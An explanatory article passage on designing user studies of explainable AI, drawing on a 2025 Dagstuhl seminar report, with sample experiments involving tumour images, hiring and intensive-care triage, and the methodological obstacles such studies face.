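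Researchers who can reach only a few specialists could pool their results if they all ran the same experiment. This was one aim of Dagstuhl Seminar 25142, a meeting of XAI researchers in Germany in spring 2025. Stumpf and colleagues' report on the seminar describes little agreement in the field on what to measure. One speaker had found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations in 160 publications, and another said that few XAI studies had been replicated. The report defines a common set of measures, such as actual and perceived understanding, and recommends checking that an explanation accurately reflects the model before testing it on people.

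Groups at the seminar also drafted three experiments for others to adapt:

- Medical experts correct an AI that classifies 20 images of tumours, three of them wrongly. A comparison group does so without explanations, and researchers test whether retraining on the corrections improves the model.
- Job applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs judge whether an AI that screens applicants is fair. Online participants can play the applicants, but the report doubts that they could convincingly play hiring managers.
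- Nurses decide which of ten patients should get the only free intensive-care bed, before and after seeing the AI's ranking. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and nurses see either no explanation or one of two kinds.

The nurse experiment would measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, and could also test how well nurses predict the AI's ranking. If each hospital can supply 26 nurses, five could supply the 128 needed to compare two groups. Dropout and similarities among nurses at the same hospital would increase the number needed.

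Each of the three designs covers only one session, but researchers could extend them. Nurses could repeat the task after one month and six months with new artificial patients of similar difficulty, while using the real system in between. Researchers could then see how nurses with months of experience respond to known errors. The error rate in the test cases would still be a problem, because a nurse who sees the AI fail in one case out of five may become more suspicious of it on the ward.

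### Obstacles that no design removes

Some AI errors are too rare to study in normal use. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases and a doctor handles 20 cases a week, the doctor will see one about every ten years. Researchers can plant such mistakes in a test, but showing a doctor three in an afternoon doesn't reproduce the experience of seeing one after a decade without any. Pooling data from many hospitals would show how often doctors catch these mistakes, but probably not whether an explanation helped.

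No study design can reveal the outcome of a decision that nobody made. A lender could approve a random sample of applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay. This would estimate the repayment rate for the group, at a cost to the lender and to borrowers who default, but it wouldn't show whether any particular rejected applicant would have repaid.

Participants also have the right to leave a study, and organisations can refuse to take part. Those that agree may be the ones most confident in their systems. Statistical corrections can adjust for differences that researchers have measured, such as age or initial trust, but not for bad experiences that participants never reported.

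Finally, a model may no longer be in use by the time a two-year study of it ends. Applying the results to its successor requires an assumption about what the two models have in common. That assumption is safer for findings about people, such as how quickly they stop reading a familiar message, than for findings about which of the model's explanations users should believe.
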